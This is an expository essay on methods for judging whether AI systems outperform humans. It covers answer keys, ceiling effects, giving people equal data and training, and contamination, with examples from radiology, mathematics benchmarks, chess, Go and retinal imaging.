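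CheXNet's answer key was also weak because it included no independent diagnosis. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored each radiologist against the labels of the other three and of CheXNet, and scored CheXNet against all four radiologists. These scores measure agreement, so a radiologist who correctly spotted a case that everyone else missed would have lost marks for it. F1 between two readers is the same whichever one serves as the key, so the published scores imply that two radiologists agreed with each other at an average F1 of about 0.37, while CheXNet agreed with a radiologist at an average of 0.435. The network had learned to give answers that radiologists tended to share, which could mean either that it was more accurate than they were or only that its answers were more typical.

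*Pneumonia Detection on Chest X-Rays Derived from a U-Net Segmentation Model* (2026) takes the low scores of both the model and the radiologists as a sign of how ambiguous pneumonia is on X-rays. Doctors normally have more information. Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledged that neither the model nor the radiologists saw the patient's history or a side view, and that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need the side view. The test therefore measured how well radiologists read a single image, which is only part of how they diagnose pneumonia.

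*CheXpert* (2019) handled the answer key better by keeping the radiologists who set it out of the comparison group. Five radiologists set the key by majority vote, and three others were compared with the model. The model beat two of the three at spotting consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), but all three beat the model at spotting atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). The key was still the opinion of radiologists, and three is a very small comparison group. Even if the model had beaten all three, 63% of radiologists could still have been better than it.

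### More attempts and more time

Someone with a 30% chance of solving a problem on each try has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in eight independent tries, since 1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94. The same solver can therefore score much higher on the best of eight attempts than on a single attempt.

The formula works for one problem but can badly mislead when applied to an average over many. Suppose a solver has a 60% chance on each of half the problems and no chance on the rest. The average score is 30% on one try and about 50% after eight tries per problem, because more attempts don't help with the half it can't solve.

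In Epoch AI's contest, eight human teams solved an average of 19% of the 23 problems. If each team had had an independent 19% chance of solving each problem, at least one team would have solved about 81% of the problems. Between them, the teams solved only 35%, because they tended to succeed and fail on the same problems. AI systems show the same pattern. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report on the benchmark's hardest set, the older model GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems (13%) in each of two runs, but only eight (17%) across both.

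At the contest, OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, then among the strongest models on FrontierMath, solved 22% of the problems (five of 23), more than the average team (19%) but less than the eight teams combined (35%). Epoch AI preferred a human figure between these, 20–30%. The average is too low because no team had all the necessary expertise, and the combined score is too high because it gives people up to eight attempts, while the model had one. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval for the model's score is roughly 10% to 42%, so the contest couldn't show whether the model was better or worse than either human figure.

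The contest problems were also harder than the full benchmark, with 70% at research level compared with 40%. Reweighting the results to match the full benchmark raised the human average to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. But the same reweighting gave o4-mini-medium 37%, about twice the 19% it had scored when Epoch AI ran it on the full benchmark. If the human figures were inflated by the same factor, they would fall to about 15% and 27%. This correction is crude, since the easier contest problems may have been easy for the model in particular, but it suggests that the 30% and 52% are unreliable.

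Teams had four and a half hours for 23 problems, which is just under 12 minutes each, or 47 to 59 minutes of one person's time if the members divided the problems among themselves. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem. Participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on average on their favourite problem. Epoch AI thought that people might do substantially better with more time, and cited research on machine learning tasks in which AI performance levelled off while people kept improving. Where that happens, the system can outperform people under a short time limit but not under a longer one, so researchers should test both at several time limits and report all the results.

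The AI side of this comparison is now out of date. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that AI systems would probably exceed the 30–50% range by the end of that year. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that by September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had set a record of 170 on Epoch's index of mathematical ability. That index isn't a percentage of problems solved, so the score can't be compared directly with the human 30%. We also still don't know how the forty people in Boston would have done with a week.

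### When both sides get full marks

A **ceiling effect** occurs when a test is too easy to distinguish the best performers. Two people who get full marks may differ greatly in ability, but the test has no questions hard enough to show the difference.

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where contestants under 20 write proofs for six problems worth seven points each, shows how a test can become too easy to separate AI systems from the best humans. Dawn (2025) reported that Google DeepMind's system earned 35 of the 42 points in 2025, a score that Google quoted the IMO's president as confirming, while five contestants earned all 42. In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced a perfect score. Seven of the 666 human contestants also earned one, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*.

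The evidence for the AI scores varies. Xiaohongshu said it had submitted its solutions to the organisers for grading, within a time limit and without human help. The investor Deedy Das reported perfect scores for four more models he had tested himself. Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) noted that only the two Chinese results had gone through official grading and AI agents had marked the other four.

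A perfect score of 42 beats the 659 contestants who dropped at least one point (98.9%) and ties with the other seven. Even if every score is right, it therefore doesn't show that a system is better than the best contestants. The IMO's own scoreboard, *Team Score Distribution* (2026), lists 42 at 100%, which a careless reader could mistake for beating everyone. The definition used earlier requires the system to score higher than the human, so no system can exceed the whole group on this exam.

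Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) are highly selected, but they don't include most of the world's best mathematicians, because professionals can't enter. About 300,000 students worldwide enter the competitions from which the six members of the American team are chosen each year, according to MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). A score in the top 1% of IMO contestants is therefore far above the ordinary range for people of that age, but it isn't direct evidence of how a system compares with professional mathematicians.

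A ceiling can also affect part of a test. All six members of the American team got full marks on problems 1 and 4, so only the other four problems were useful for ranking them. Harder problems would separate the contestants, but they can also be too hard to measure human performance. In September 2026 Epoch AI announced a benchmark of 68 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August. A system that solves one will have done something nobody had done before, but the human score starts at zero because Epoch AI left out every Erdős problem that people had already solved.

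## Giving people the same data and training

An AI system may also beat people because the people had less to work with. "The same data" can mean the same inputs for the case at hand, such as the same X-ray or chess position, or the same examples to learn from. In the CheXNet study, the radiologists and the network saw the same images, but the network had been trained on a large collection of similar X-rays with labels attached, while the radiologists had learned in hospitals.

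Giving a system and people the same inputs is enough to compare the system with people as they are now, but a claim about what trained people could produce also requires giving the people equal training.

### Limits on seeing and answering

Even equal inputs are hard to arrange. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrowed from linguistics the distinction between competence, which is what someone knows, and performance, which is what they do when asked to show it. A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone argues that researchers comparing people with machines often mistake a limit on performance for a lack of competence. He wants them to allow for differences in eyesight, memory, speed and permitted answers before drawing conclusions about ability. *Anthropocentric bias in language model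 evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models.

One of his examples concerns image-recognition networks that confidently label abstract patterns as familiar objects. A person would describe one such pattern as grey bars on a swirling background, but a network labels it a crossword puzzle. The network had to choose from a fixed list of labels that didn't include "grey bars". Zhou and Firestone put people under a similar restriction, offering them the network's label alongside others drawn at random from the list. People chose the network's label more often than chance would predict, so at least part of the original difference came from the answers available rather than from a difference in perception.

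A comparison can also mislead when people and machines receive identical inputs. Firestone describes an experiment in which people and networks tried to recognise objects from small cropped patches. People did well down to a certain size and then failed abruptly, while the networks got worse gradually. But the experimenters had chosen the patches by testing people. When another group chose patches by testing networks, the networks failed abruptly too. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) likewise warn in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that researchers' human point of reference can distort how they interpret such results.

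The same problem affects claims that a system is superhuman at video games. Firestone notes that machine players often see the whole map at all times and react faster than any person can. Better strategy may contribute little to a win under those conditions.

Firestone wants to know whether people and machines think alike, so he tries to remove every superficial limit. But for someone choosing between a doctor and a program, the program's ability to work without tiring is a real advantage, as it was for the spam filter. For claims about what trained people *could* produce, it is reasonable to remove only the limits that training, rest or ordinary equipment would overcome.

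### Doctors and an AI on the same cases

A Microsoft study shows how much that rule matters. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. Each case starts with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI system can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file acts as gatekeeper and reveals findings only on request. If the published case doesn't include a requested test, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was not relevant.

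A second language model marks the diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale, and a score of four or five counts as correct. This marker was OpenAI's o3, which also powered Microsoft's best system, so it might have favoured its own style of answer. Doctors therefore marked 112 of the diagnoses independently. They disagreed with o3's marking on five, and in four of those o3 had been too strict.

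The human group consisted of 21 generalists from the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. They attempted the 56 most recent cases through the same text interface, completing 36 each on average. The AI scores below are for all 304 cases, but the systems tended to do better on the recent 56, so this difference doesn't give them an advantage.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
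|---|---|---|
| Generalist doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Microsoft's system, cheaper setting | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| Microsoft's system, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Microsoft's system has one model play a panel of five doctors. For example, one doctor keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and another argues against the leading one. In the most accurate setting, several panels work separately and another panel picks the final answer.

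In this test, "the same data" means the same access to data, because each side sees only what it requests. In one case, a patient hospitalised for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Microsoft's panel requested that detail and reached the diagnosis for $795, whereas o3 alone suspected antibiotics, ordered a brain scan, spent $3,431 and got it wrong. The doctors' low score may therefore reflect poor questions as well as poor reasoning. Earlier studies tested reasoning alone by giving the model the whole case at the start. But the AI's advantage doesn't come from ordering more tests, since its cheaper setting had lower diagnostic costs than the doctors.

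Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap. One of the four radiologists compared with CheXNet outscored it, but here even the best of the 21 doctors scored only 41%. Most of the 56 cases appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorised answers probably explain little of the gap.

The obvious objection is that the doctors had to work from memory. They had no colleagues to consult, and Nori and colleagues barred them from search engines, language models and other online medical sources because the original cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer. Nori and colleagues also wanted to measure the doctors' "intrinsic diagnostic capabilities" rather than those of an AI tool. They accept that doctors normally look things up, consult colleagues and refer hard cases to specialists, and they call their human score a first-order approximation.

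This explains the ban, but it doesn't support a claim about what doctors could produce. If the cases had been unpublished, the doctors could have used their usual references without finding the answers. The choice of generalists matters at least as much as the ban. Nori and colleagues say that medicine is too vast for one person to master, and they ask whether the right comparison is a single physician or a hospital-like team. The doctors produced 764 diagnoses, nearly 14 per case, so the share of cases that at least one of them solved would be a rough guide to what a group might achieve.

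The doctors may also have put too little effort into each case. The study set no time limit but asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent 11.8 minutes on each. The journal chooses these cases because they are difficult and instructive, and every patient in them turns out to be ill. Microsoft's developers had 248 earlier cases to refine their system with, while the doctors never learned whether their answers were right. This difference can't explain much of the gap, though, because o3 scored 78.6% with only a basic prompt.

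The study is good evidence that, on rare and difficult cases, these systems outperform a generalist working alone, quickly and from memory. It can't show whether they outperform a specialist who can consult the literature, let alone a hospital's staff working together.

### Learning to read a retina

Giving people the same training as an AI system means teaching them the system's task. A good test is a task that people can't do at all beforehand, such as recognising a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which neural networks can do. Ophthalmologists see these photographs constantly, but they don't learn to recognise sex from them and have no medical need to.

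Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, set out to find which features a network used to tell male eyes from female eyes, and to teach those features to people. They trained the network on about 3,300 images of healthy eyes, made heat maps of the areas that most influenced its answers, and altered images so that the network would classify them as more male or more female. The altered images suggested that men have more prominent blood vessels and a more prominent optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye.

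These pictures are open to interpretation, so Delavari and colleagues treated them only as a source of ideas. They wrote 14 specific hypotheses and tested them on 100 new images. Nine passed, and five of those passed again on another 400 images. Male eyes had longer vessels with more branches and more junctions, greater vessel coverage in one quarter of the retina, and a darker area around the optic disc.

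The lesson took about 15 minutes. Participants saw a presentation on the differences and practised on 50 pairs of images, picking the male eye and learning the right answer each time. Before and after the lesson, they took a test of 100 pairs without feedback.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 26 ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| 31 people with no experience of retinal images | 52.0% | 66.2% |

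Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Neither group did significantly better than that before the lesson, but both clearly did afterwards. The claim in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* that ophthalmologists can't detect sex above chance levels is true only of ophthalmologists who haven't had the lesson.

We can compare these scores directly with the network's area under the curve, which was 0.66 on one set of images and 0.73 on another. Those figures are equivalent to ranking 66% and 73% of male-female pairs correctly, and the participants also had to rank a male eye against a female one. People therefore roughly matched the network they had learned from, although not necessarily on the same images.

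The trained ophthalmologists were still far behind the best network. Delavari and colleagues cite one that reached 0.97 after training on 1.78 million images. The ophthalmologists' scores had a standard deviation of about four points, so a score of 97% would be more than seven standard deviations above their average.

But the people had practised on only 100 images. At five seconds per image, they could look through the smaller network's training set in under five hours and the larger one's in about 2,500 hours, or 14 months of full-time work. Nobody knows what score a person would reach after that much practice.

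The participants' results also suggest that they learned more than the presentation taught. If a trait follows a bell curve in both sexes, and the averages differ by *d* standard deviations, someone who judges by that trait alone will get a share Φ(*d*/√2) of pairs right, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The strongest of the five differences, the number of junctions, had *d* = 0.30 in the final check, so judging by it alone would get 58% of pairs right. A perfect observer combining all five would get only 65% if the differences were independent, which they aren't, since three of them describe the same network of vessels. So people who scored 66% had probably picked up other cues during practice, unless the test images happened to be easier than average.

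Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with a study by Biederman and Shiffrar on sorting day-old chicks by sex, a job said to require long experience. Novices quickly matched professionals once the researchers explained one simple distinguishing feature. In both cases, finding the feature seems to be harder than learning to use it. People chosen for a comparison group because of their experience may still lack the relevant training.

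### Grandmasters and Go professionals

Nobody had practised judging a person's sex from a retinal image, so people had plenty of room to improve quickly. Chess is a harder test because people have studied it for centuries. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and it plays far better than any person.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players lacked. When the program processes a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, represented by a vector *v*. They searched for the *v* with the smallest sum of absolute values, ‖*v*‖₁, that satisfied constraints tying it to the concept. Minimising this sum pushes many entries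 of *v* to zero, which removes irrelevant information. They used sequences of moves as well as single positions, so the method could find ideas behind a plan.

The researchers then discarded concepts that contained nothing specific to AlphaZero's games compared with human games. They also tested whether each concept helped another AI system that had not previously learned it. They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles. In one position, most players would capture with a rook on the side of the board where the fighting is. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup on the other side.

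Four leading grandmasters, including former world champions, attempted puzzles before and after studying AlphaZero's moves, and all four improved at finding the moves it would choose. If each player's score had been equally likely to rise or fall for unrelated reasons, all four would have risen one time in 16, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. Some of the gain may also have come from practice with this sort of puzzle. The players were scored on agreement with AlphaZero, which is a better standard than CheXNet's agreement with radiologists because AlphaZero's game results demonstrate its strength, but it is still not an independent measure of whether a move is correct.

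Even a perfect score would have shown only that people can learn particular ideas. To play like AlphaZero, a grandmaster would have to recognise when each idea applies throughout a whole game, without a puzzle to signal that there is something to find.

Go offers evidence from real games. In 2016, AlphaGo, another DeepMind system, beat the champion Lee Sedol with moves that astonished commentators. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines how the arrival of such programs affected human play, using a superhuman Go program to analyze more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021.

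Shin and colleagues found that professionals began to make significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. The professionals also played previously unrecorded moves more often, and those moves became associated with better decisions. If players had only memorised the programs' most common moves, we might expect less variety over time. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs prompted players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

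This was not an experiment, so other changes in how professionals trained may have contributed. But it covers far more decisions than any teaching study could collect, and the players had strong reasons to try hard. People could do better than the older professionals' record suggested. The improvement doesn't mean that anyone has caught up with the programs.

### What success and failure in teaching show

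If people learn to produce an output, it is within the range of trained humans, at least up to the level they reached. Delavari's participants showed that people can get 66% of pairs right, but that result doesn't establish whether people can get 97%.

The source of the training also matters. In the retina study, people learned to sort the images by sex in 15 minutes, but researchers had first found the features with a network's help. The experiment showed that people can sort retinas once they have been taught these features, but it didn't test whether people could find the features unaided. Anyone claiming that a system exceeds trained people should say whether the training may include lessons extracted from the system. If it may, the range of what trained people can do will grow whenever researchers find a better way to explain what the system does.

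Failure is much weaker evidence, because the teaching may have been bad. Ophthalmologists scored close to guessing before the lesson, and someone who tested them only then might have concluded that the human eye can't pick up the signal. The gap between 66% and 97% may also be due to the teaching. People learned from a network that itself got only 66% to 73% of pairs right, so there may not have been much more they could learn from it.

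Failure becomes more informative as researchers rule out other explanations. Firestone gives the example of chimpanzees, which don't learn to speak English even when people raise them. That proves little about their capacity for language, because their vocal tracts may be unable to make the sounds. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky while he lived with a human family. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. This made a lack of linguistic ability a more plausible explanation for the failure.

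A useful check, which Schut and colleagues ran before involving any grandmasters, is whether a second AI system can learn from the examples. If it can, the examples contain the necessary information. If people then fail to learn from the same examples, researchers can vary the explanations and extend the practice. Scores that stop rising under several teaching methods, even for the best learners, would be fairly good evidence of a human limit.

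Some advantages may be impossible to teach simply because they depend on computing power. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning from familiar knowledge, and knowledge that people don't have. Their method targets the last two. Older chess programs were strong because they examined far more variations than a person can. A grandmaster could fully understand how such a program worked and still be unable to do the same during a game.

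### More reading than a lifetime allows

A person could look at every image used to train a retinal network, but could not read all the text used to train a large language model. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 44 million words a year, or 2.6 billion in 60 years. Training sets for large language models contain trillions of words, and reading a single trillion would take about 380 such lifetimes.

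Most of those words are irrelevant to any given task, though. A doctor diagnosing a rare cancer needs the literature on that cancer, not the rest of the internet. A fair test could therefore divide the relevant reading among specialists, as hospitals already do, and assess them as a team. It could instead let people search a library, but this is a worse substitute because a doctor who has never heard of a disease may not know to look it up, whereas a model that has learned the literature may recognise it from the symptoms.

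Researchers could also reduce the system's advantage by training a model on only as much text as a person could read. That would be a good test of how efficiently people and models learn, but it would not measure the abilities of the larger model that people use.

Assessors could also build a task on new material, such as the rules of an invented game, and give both sides the same documents and practice. This equalises only what they learn during the test. People bring a lifetime of experience to it and can't set that aside. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* gives the example of a driver who, when watching for pedestrians, can't separate what they know about pedestrians from the rest of their knowledge. Even the small retinal network began as a network already trained on ordinary photographs.

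Humans therefore cannot be given exactly the same data as a language model, and the best human comparison depends on who would otherwise do the work. A large hospital has specialists and a library, so an AI system there should be compared with a team that uses both. Nori and colleagues also have remote and poorly resourced clinics in mind. For a generalist working alone in such a clinic, 19.9% may be closer to the real alternative, although even that doctor could consult a textbook.

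## Telling new results from human work in the training data

A language model draws on more human writing than anyone could read in a lifetime, but that writing might also limit it. During training, the model learns to predict the next word in text that people wrote. If it did this perfectly, it would write what a person would have written, so it seems it could at best match the most capable people whose writing it learned from.

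Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved a version of this argument in *Transcendence* (2024). Suppose *k* experts each supply an equal share of the training data, and expert *i* gives answer *y* to question *x* with probability *fᵢ(y | x)*. The model that best predicts these data reproduces the average, (1/*k*) Σ *fᵢ(y | x)*. If it draws its answers at random from that average, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's.

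The proof assumes that the model answers at random in this way, that all experts contribute equally on every question, and that the model learns only from their answers. Real systems often meet none of these conditions.

### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

If three judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, a model that imitates a randomly chosen judge is also right 70% of the time. If the judges' mistakes are also independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. This is the sum of the probabilities that all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) and that exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441). The majority of eleven such judges is right 92% of the time.

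A language model can reproduce this vote without extra training. If two of the three judges would say yes to a question, the model gives "yes" a probability of about two thirds, so it can match the majority by picking the more likely answer. A setting called **temperature** controls how often it does so. At a temperature of 1, the model gives each answer as often as its predicted probabilities imply. Near 0, it almost always gives the most likely one.

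Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained three small language models on games from the website Lichess, using games by players rated up to 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for the third. The training data contained only the text of the moves and the result, with no board, rules or player ratings. Each model played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three difficulty levels, and forfeited a game if it couldn't produce a legal move in five tries.

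At a temperature of 0.001, the models that learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500, though elsewhere the paper gives about 1450 for the first model. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent should score about 93% of the points. At higher temperatures the models lost their advantage over the training players, as the proof predicts.

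Most of the gain came from a few positions. The low temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the 1000 model's chance of winning from 37.8% to 39.95% on average, but by more than five percentage points in some positions. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then make one terrible move. If different players blunder in different positions, the most popular move is usually not a blunder.

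The 1500 model didn't exceed its teachers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes them. They found less variety in the moves of the stronger groups, which fits this explanation, though three models are a weak test of it. Voting can't remove errors that everyone makes, and it can lower accuracy. If each of the three judges were right 40% of the time, the majority would be right 35% of the time.

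None of these models exceeded what people can do. The third model was trained on games by players rated up to 1500, a level many people reach, and Stockfish's weakest setting in the test was rated slightly higher. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions an expert couldn't devise. *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*, an article in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, cites the result as support for the view that such models are a way of pooling human skill.

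### Specialists and combined knowledge

An imitator can also benefit from people's tendency to write about what they know. Suppose a lawyer gets 90% of legal questions and 50% of medical questions right, and a doctor does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of each, both score 70%. Suppose also that the lawyer wrote 80% of the legal text in the training data and the doctor wrote the other 20%, with the shares reversed for medical text. Even a model that imitates them by drawing answers at random in these proportions would be right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of the time on both subjects, compared with 70% overall for each person.

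A model that imitates human writing gives expert answers only on subjects where the people who write most also know most. Cunningham (2023) points out in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that a model which answers questions about water like a hydrologist will also answer questions about astrology like an astrologer.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the chess study, tested these effects on a large collection of facts about people and places with made-up names. The facts were fictional, so the models couldn't have learned them anywhere else. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote the training text.

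A model that learned from 100 experts, each with only 20% of the facts right, answered over 80% of questions correctly at low temperature. Most of the experts were wrong about any given fact, but their wrong answers were scattered over many names while the right ones agreed. In another experiment, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts, and the model was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew.

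Abreu and colleagues also asked questions that no expert could answer alone. For example, a question might ask in which city a person's employer is based, when one expert knows who the employer is and another knows where its head office is. The model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. It answered more than 60% correctly when it first wrote out the intermediate step, but this splits the question into two, each of which some expert could have answered.

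The experts could have done all of this themselves if they had met and talked, by voting, deferring to whoever knew the subject, or sharing facts. So the models outperformed every individual expert but did not show that they could outperform the experts working as a team.

Cunningham proposes a much more demanding test, in which a system must beat, on each question, whichever person came closest to the right answer. He thinks voting and specialisation aren't enough to pass it. But this test chooses the best person in hindsight. If a hundred people answer a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, at least one will almost certainly be right, so even a perfect system could only tie. It would be fairer to compare the system with a team that has to choose its answer before seeing the key.

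### Learning from outcomes

Human writing also contains facts that the writers didn't understand. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* (If Anyone Builds It) gives the example of Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s but never worked out the laws of their motion. A model trained to predict the next position of Mars in his journal would improve by learning how Mars moves, because what Brahe wrote depended on where Mars was.

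Cunningham adds that the wording of the request would then matter. A model might answer with the astronomers' theory if asked where Venus will be in June, but give a better prediction if asked to continue an astronomer's log. Both examples are hypothetical, and the page on Brahe cites studies in which language models trained on orbital paths failed to apply Newton's laws. The examples show that a model trained on human data could outperform the people who produced the data, but not that today's models have done so in this way.

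AlphaGo learned from a large number of human games before it beat Lee Sedol, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, became even stronger by playing only against itself. The rules of Go determine who has won, so a program can discover that a move works even if no person would have played it. Similarly, the networks that sorted retinal photographs by sex could learn from each patient's sex, which ophthalmologists couldn't have identified from the picture.

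A system can also learn more from people's judgements than from their examples, since many people can recognise good work that they couldn't produce. Cunningham cites a study that trained a model on people's ratings of summaries. Readers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. He warns that the human writers may not have been aiming for the qualities the raters rewarded, which would make the comparison less fair.

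The imitation argument therefore can't rule out a superhuman result. But an impressive result isn't necessarily new, because the training data may already contain it.

### Credit for work people had already done

**Contamination** occurs when a system's training data or inputs include test answers or human work that contains them. It caused an embarrassing episode in October 2025 involving the hundreds of problems that Paul Erdős posed. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects these problems on a website and marks each as open or solved.

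Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then claimed in a since-deleted post that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that GPT-5 had found references to papers that solved them. According to The Decoder, "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

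Some of the criticism went too far. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had taken answers from the internet and presented them as its own. By Bloom's account, it had found the relevant papers, and Sellke's wording allowed for that. It was a mistake to treat a search result as a proof, but finding papers that the keeper of the list had missed is useful. It would be fair to compare the model's search with a librarian's or a specialist's.

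It would also be a mistake to dismiss later claims because of this one. Epoch AI and Bloom have since built a test from these problems. In the paper about it, *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe AI solutions to three famous problems as a "watershed moment". Mathematicians had written numerous papers on all three. One was the unit distance conjecture. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that an AI had disproved it. But Adamczewski and Bloom also say that many of the Erdős problems that AI systems solved were obscure and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques.

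A case in biology is harder to classify. In early 2025, Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses, worked on a question that José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had already answered in unpublished work. The question was how a family of mobile pieces of DNA gets into so many species of bacteria. The system's leading hypothesis matched the group's answer, which was that the DNA travels in virus-like particles that take their tails from different viruses, and the tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter.

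Sceptics pointed out that the group had published a paper in 2023 reporting that these particles take viral tails. The complete answer was unpublished, so the system probably didn't copy it, but the 2023 paper left much less to work out. Nobody knows how many microbiologists would have reached the same answer given the same papers and question. Testing this would have provided a human baseline for the result.

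Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. If that account is right, human work could have reached Claude through a conversation as well as through the training data. Checking when the model's training ended wouldn't reveal this, so an assessor would need to examine what the group told Claude and whether that information could have reached the later work on the discovery.

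Contamination is a matter of degree. GPT-5's ten problems are at one extreme, since complete solutions were already in print. A proof that combines known methods in a new way, as most human research does, is much further from that extreme. Adamczewski and Bloom say that it is often hard to judge where a given solution falls.

### Problems with unpublished answers

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay by the mathematician Terence Tao, shows how many details a claim about AI in research can omit. His template for such a claim is that some AI tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research tasks in some fields with some success rate. Anyone making such a claim should replace each "some" with specifics.

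First Proof tries to do that while also preventing contamination. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research. They had proved the answers but hadn't shared them, and they kept the proofs encrypted for a short time while others tried the questions. This first round was informal. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that publicly available models confidently wrote proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review. Human experts worked alongside OpenAI's models, and OpenAI at one point believed that at least six of its attempts were probably correct. Mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of those six.

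For the second round, the organisers ran the systems themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) lists them as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three **harnesses**, which are programs that call existing models repeatedly and combine their work. For the third, in October 2026, each system had 24 hours and no human input, and about thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. First Proof (2026) reports these scores and total costs for the two entrants that improved between rounds:

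| Entrant | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, an academic harness | 7 of 10, $3,200 | 9 of 10, $1,888 |
| OpenAI's model, queried directly | 5 of 10, $117 | 7 of 10, $36 |

The OpenAI model in the third round was the newer GPT-6 Astra. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives the best second-round score as six or seven, presumably because some verdicts were borderline. Each round used ten different problems, so part of the improvement may come from an easier set. But the problems were still hard enough that a harness built on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, made major errors in all ten answers, at a cost of about $2,000.

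These results are strong evidence that the leading systems can find proofs they haven't seen. The results can't show that a system exceeds people, because a person had already solved every problem with a proof of at most 12 pages. There is also no human score to compare with 9 out of 10. The contributors chose questions they had already answered, and nobody asked other mathematicians to attempt all ten in a day. A specialist in geometry might do badly on the statistics problem, just as the teams in Epoch AI's contest struggled without an expert in every field.

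Keeping the answers unpublished also doesn't rule out other forms of contamination, because a proof can rely heavily on published ideas. The referees judged that only four of Astra's ten answers cited earlier work adequately, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. Readers couldn't rely on the other answers to identify which steps were new.

### Problems nobody had solved

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI announced in September 2026, is a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems. Bloom chose the conjectures he considered the most interesting and difficult of those still open on his site. Each would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person resolved it. A system must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof. The system works alone and offline, with a library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, and gets one attempt at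 each problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Luck is an unlikely explanation for Astra's lead on those two problems, although it could easily explain a two-problem difference in the official run alone. When Adamczewski and Bloom later gave Astra more attempts, it solved one problem in all six tries and the other in all four, counting the official run.

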